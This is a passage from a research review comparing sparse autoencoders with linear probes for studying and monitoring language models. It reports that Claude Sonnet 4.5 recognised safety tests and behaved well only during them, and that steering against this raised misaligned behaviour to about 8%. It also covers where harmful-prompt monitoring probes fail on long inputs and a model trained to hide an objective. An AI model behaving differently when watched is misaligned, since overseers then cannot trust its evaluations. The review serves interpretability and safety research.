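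Here too, the team still saw value in SAEs, calling them a powerful tool for finding things nobody thought to look for. It credited them with showing, for example, that language models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. But the team thought researchers who already know which concept they want to study are better off building a dataset for it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the new strategy, Nanda (2025) likewise said that SAEs were "pretty great" for coming up with hypotheses but did worse than steering vectors and linear probes at changing or detecting a known concept.

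The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning. Its main example comes from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which was checking Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions. The tests at first found none, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well during them. The researchers took the difference in activations between two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this simple method, although the DeepMind team says it would have expected them to make such steering easier a year earlier.

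This is a single example, and it concerns steering, so it does not directly support the findings on probing. Google DeepMind also mentions a counterexample in a footnote. Nguyen and colleagues found that SAEs seemed better for building classifiers that detect personal information, though they were worse on English-only data. This is almost the reverse of the "living room" latent, which worked in English and failed in French. Whether SAE probes carry over to other languages seems to depend a lot on the concept and the SAE.

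The strategy also changed because models had become capable enough for researchers to study behaviour such as a model recognising that it is being tested, and because the team was disappointed with what it and others had achieved through reverse engineering in general. The probing results mattered most for the narrower decision about SAEs.

### More SAEs, and probes for Gemini

The team went on releasing SAEs. In December 2025 it published Gemma Scope 2, a collection covering every layer of the ten Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. The release also includes transcoders, related networks that learn to reproduce what part of a model computes from its input. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeats that it has deprioritised fundamental research on such tools but hopes the collection will be useful to others. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall,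 Conmy and colleagues, 2025) attributes the release to a surge of recent work that used SAEs to study how models carry out complex, multi-step behaviour.

The new SAEs reflect several lessons from the March post. The team released SAEs for the base models along with versions trained further for the chat models, as it had recommended after the harmful-intent experiment. It also used a form of the Matryoshka objective and added a penalty to keep latents from being active on a large share of tokens. The announcement does not report whether these improvements to the SAEs also make SAE probes better.

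The harmful-intent experiment had convinced the DeepMind team that ordinary linear probes could monitor models effectively with little compute. But while developing cyberattack probes for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues found that simple probes had serious weaknesses too. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, where a harmful request could sit among large amounts of harmless code.

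| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe on short windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

A linear probe that averages over the whole text misses nearly every attack because the harmful request is such a small part of the text. Taking the highest moving average fixes this but produces many false alarms. For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues selected a design that applies an attention probe to ten tokens at a time and uses the highest score. Across all their tests, it came fairly close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's performance at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. An attention probe trained on long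 prompts also worked well, but the long prompts made training 22 times as expensive.

These long-prompt results limit what the near-perfect score from March 2025 shows, because the earlier experiment used much shorter prompts and measured only AUC. A deployed probe also needs a cut-off that still works when the inputs change. But the new results do not support SAEs, since the main comparison included no SAE probes.

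By the middle of 2026 the team was publishing mostly on other subjects. The five newest posts in its list of research updates, *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, were about how models behave when they recognise a test, agents that look for differences between models, and the effects of finetuning. None had SAEs in its title. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic that December, away from a long-term effort to break models down into interpretable parts and towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

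## What the result can and cannot show

Researchers who still favour SAEs have mostly accepted the study's numbers but disputed the conclusions drawn from them. Their most basic objection is that even an SAE that worked perfectly could do worse than the baselines in this comparison.

### Would a perfect SAE win?

A dense probe is trained on labels for the concept it has to detect, whereas an SAE learns its latents without labels, before anyone has chosen a task. After Google DeepMind's announcement, Marks argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people understand, with nothing missing, sparse probes on its latents might not generalise much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought this hypothesis might have been true and was glad someone had checked,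 but he did not see it as a claim about SAEs. If it is false, that counts against interpretability more broadly. Marks also does not regard a linear probe as an interpretability method when people use it only to classify and never examine the direction it has learned.

Kantamneni and colleagues concede part of this, writing that even a model's "true" representations might give a probe only a mild advantage, and that probing is still a proxy for usefulness. They suggest repeating the test on toy models with known features, such as models trained on board games.

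Another commenter in the thread with Marks pointed out that the model's concepts may not match the labels. Suppose an SAE finds the model's own concept of harmful intent, which agrees closely but not perfectly with the benchmark's definition. A dense probe can fit the benchmark's definition, while a sparse probe is limited to the model's concept and scores lower. The latent may still predict the model's behaviour better, so the commenter suggested testing whether SAEs help predict, for example, whether the model will refuse a request.

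Nanda replied to Marks that he would have been happy with "close but worse performance" from SAEs. A large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a single concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor. This argument applies better to DeepMind's experiment than to the study's ordinary test data, where the gaps were mostly small. Kantamneni and colleagues list individual scores for 46 datasets, and on 36 of them the last-token SAE probe with the higher L0 came within 0.03 AUC of logistic regression or beat it. Many of those datasets are easy enough that both probes score close to 1.0, but by Nanda's standard most of these results are not strong evidence against SAEs.

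*SynthSAEBench* helps here because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso know the true features of their artificial activations. They treated each latent as a detector for the feature whose direction it matched best, and counted the feature as detected whenever the latent was active. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases detected):

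$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, trained on the same activations with the true labels, averaged 0.974.

Every feature in this data is a single direction and every label stands for exactly one feature, so a messy concept or a badly matched label cannot explain the gap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem lies in how people design and train SAEs. However, they gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, and an SAE with too few latents can reduce its reconstruction error by blending features together. They chose this ratio deliberately because they expect a real model always to have more features than its SAE has latents.

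Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, removed that handicap. They generated activations from 3,200 known features and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. The test was harsh, since it packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions. But if SAEs for language models also miss rare features, a probe for a rare concept may have no good latent to use.

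Neither experiment tests a perfect SAE, but the probe scores in *SynthSAEBench* suggest how well one might do. A latent in an ordinary SAE is a linear function of the activation with a cut-off, so a linear probe trained on the true labels shows roughly how well such a latent could do. Even an excellent SAE of this kind would probably only match the probes when labels are plentiful, which supports Marks. The shortfall from 0.974 to 0.88 supports Nanda's suspicion that current SAEs learn flawed versions of the concepts.

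The two scores are not perfectly comparable. The probes covered the 4,096 most common features, while the SAE score covered whichever features the latents matched. Each latent also worked alone and without labels, whereas the study's SAE probes used labels to choose and combine up to 128 latents. The comparison does not cover settings with scarce or noisy labels, where Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help most.

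### Concepts nobody has labelled

A second group of critics thinks probing misses what SAEs are good for. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to use SAEs for discovery. They sort the evidence by whether the researcher can name the concept in advance. SAEs have often lost to simpler methods at probing, steering and unlearning, which all start with a named concept. The successes cited in *Position* end with a concept that the researcher could not have specified beforehand. That concept can be familiar, since a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it affects how many people click on a headline.

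Their main example is a method that Movva and colleagues developed to find out what makes people engage with news headlines. They trained an SAE on text embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text, and selected the latents that best predicted engagement. A language model then described what each one responded to, and each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. The researchers compared this method with choosing numbers directly from the embeddings, asking a language model for hypotheses, topic modelling and counting short phrases. The SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than these baselines, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva is also an author of the position paper, so this is not an outside assessment, but the baselines are sensible.

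Peng and colleagues also explain why a flawed latent does less harm in discovery. Once researchers have used a latent to form a hypothesis about a concept, they can label the headlines for that concept directly and check whether it predicts clicks. They no longer need the latent, so it matters little if the latent missed some examples. On this view, the study's "living room" latent would be a good source of ideas even though it was a poor detector in French.

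Nanda accepted that SAEs were still promising for discovery, but called this a weaker claim than the original one. People had also hoped that SAEs would represent concepts crisply and break activations down completely, and he thought probing was a reasonable test of those hopes. Marks disagreed that it was a reasonable test, but agreed that anyone who had counted on a complete and accurate breakdown should now be much less optimistic. He had always treated SAEs as a fancy kind of clustering with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms.

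Tests of SAEs for discovery also need strong baselines. Marks gives the example of an auditing game he worked on, in which teams tried to uncover an objective that researchers had trained a model to hide. SAEs had looked impressive there, but semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, proved a good way to investigate the training data without looking inside the model. Another participant in the exchange was unsure whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need only the model's outputs. Those methods also avoid the large amount of compute needed to train an SAE. But researchers can reuse a trained SAE for many questions, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* counts this among the better reasons to use one.

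Some uses do not fit neatly into either of Peng's categories. Marks estimated that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding unforeseen problems. He put more weight on cases where people know which concept worries them but have no data that isolates it. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. Marks and his co-workers removed the latents that a person judged to be about gender, without needing examples labelled for gender. He considers this a fair test of interpretability because the method depends partly on the person's understanding of the latents. In the study's sparse probes, by contrast, an algorithm picks the latents that separate the classes.

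Deleting gendered words from the biographies, a simple baseline, also did well at reducing the classifier's reliance on gender. This made Marks less confident that his method would work on harder problems. Another commenter doubted that the situation would come up often in practice, since people could usually put the same effort into collecting better data. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a weaker version of the same test when they pruned irrelevant latents from their probes. It was weaker because they used a language model to judge relevance.

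### Layers, pooling and binarised latents

Other critics accept probing as a test but think the SAE probes were weaker than they needed to be. One reader objected to using layer 20 for every task, since a model may represent one concept with a few clear directions at layer 12 and another at layer 30. At the wrong layer, a dense probe can still add up thousands of weak signals, and some of the baselines can combine them nonlinearly. A bad choice of layer should hurt an SAE probe more because it is limited to 16 latents. The reader proposed including every method at several layers in the quiver.

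In the discussion that followed, the defence was that using one layer per model probably made little difference, although it favoured dense probes somewhat. The later work discussed here does not settle the matter. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* also uses one layer per model, and lists a comparison of layers as future work because nobody knows in advance which layer is best for a concept.

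The study's method of choosing latents may also have weakened the smaller probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that rescaling the latents before ranking them improved probes with fewer than 32 latents, but that the simpler rule, without rescaling, was good enough for larger ones. This would affect the 16-latent probes more than the 128-latent probes, which were stronger anyway.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* also tests a more extreme shortage of positive examples than the study did, with as few as one spam email to 1,750 harmless ones. When GPT-4o-mini wrote extra spam to enlarge the training set, SAE probes kept improving even with 10 or 20 times as many positive examples. Linear probes levelled off, and probes based on the average activation of each class got much worse. This is weak evidence that SAE probes resist poor training data, as people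 had hoped. But a probe can keep improving for longer without becoming the best, and spam is an easy concept for a modern language model.

The best-known positive result on classification comes from Gallifant and colleagues, who found that SAE probes beat the baselines on safety-related datasets. Unlike the study, they combined latents from many tokens, used the whole dictionary instead of a few chosen latents, and binarised the latents, recording only whether each one was active. Binarising might help if a latent's activation strength is mostly noise, and it prevents latents with large values from dominating.

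Kantamneni and colleagues also tested binarised latents and report that binarising "does not significantly help". They point out that Gallifant and colleagues compared their multi-token SAE probes only with baselines that saw a single token. The study's pooling experiment had shown how much better such a comparison can make SAE probes look. This makes Gallifant and colleagues' positive result much less convincing but does not refute it, because the study's pooled SAE probes used 128 latents, not the full dictionary, and its datasets were different.

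*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* takes the view that both papers can be right about their own comparisons. To find out why they disagree, the survey proposes testing several SAEs with the same rules for choosing latents, alongside dense probes given the same labels and the same amount of tuning.

Kantamneni and colleagues accept that further work might produce an SAE probe that beats their baselines, but they say researchers should put equal effort into improving the baselines. This is a fair rule for comparing methods, though it means no single study can show that SAE probes will never beat the baselines.

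### Newer SAEs and partly random ones

The SAEs in the main experiment date from 2024, so better ones might change the result. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, October 2026) introduced a design that applies a learned linear transformation to the activations, then uses the same set of directions to detect features and to rebuild the transformed activations. Whether a latent is active depends much more on how well the activation lines up with the latent's direction than it does in an ordinary SAE, where a latent can be active partly because it has a large weight or a favourable offset.

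On the 36 probing tasks in SAEBench, the new SAEs were more accurate than the available alternatives of the same width at both layers of Gemma-2-2B tested. On the study's 113 datasets, the improvement was marginal. An older Matryoshka SAE with about 32,000 latents did about as well as the new SAEs at one layer and better at the other. The new SAEs might improve with more training, since they were trained on only about 29 million tokens, a tenth as many as some of the alternatives.

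Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues' results do not support their claim that improved SAEs, including their own, have addressed the study's objections. Their SAEs beat "dense activations" on SAEBench, but this baseline is weak because its probes use at most 32 individual numbers from the activation vector, while the study's dense probes used the whole vector. They also describe their own results on the 113 datasets as consistent with the study's finding that SAEs offer little advantage.

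The two benchmarks gave different results, which also shows how much the choice of tasks matters. SAEBench's 36 tasks come from only eight datasets, on subjects such as professions, product reviews and programming languages. The study's collection is broader, and Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues consider its tasks more complex. A new SAE could easily appear to be a much larger improvement on one benchmark than on the other.

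It is also unclear how much a better probing score reveals about an SAE. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs while holding some of their parts at or near random values, and compared them with fully trained SAEs on real activations:

| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing accuracy | 0.69 | 0.72 |
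| Causal editing score | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The causal editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country a city is in, without changing the others. Full training made surprisingly little difference on all four measures.

"Partly random" covers several set-ups, and some are less random than they sound. In the mildest, each latent's direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. That leaves plenty of room for learning, because two random directions in such a large space are nearly always close to a right angle apart. A stricter version kept the directions fixed at their random starting values and trained only the encoder. In one comparison, it matched the fully trained SAE's probing accuracy of 0.70. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder's directions, so that chance largely determined what each latent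 responded to, accuracy fell to 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the number of latents explains much of this. Among more than 70,000 latents, a few will correlate with almost any broad concept by chance, and the probe picks the best one. A small gain in probing accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a new SAE has learned better concepts. By the same reasoning, an SAE might learn much better concepts without its probing score rising much. These tests used a single latent per probe and the concepts in SAEBench, so the figures may not apply to the study's larger probes and 113 datasets. The researchers present their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves, and propose requiring new designs to beat partly random ones by a wide margin.
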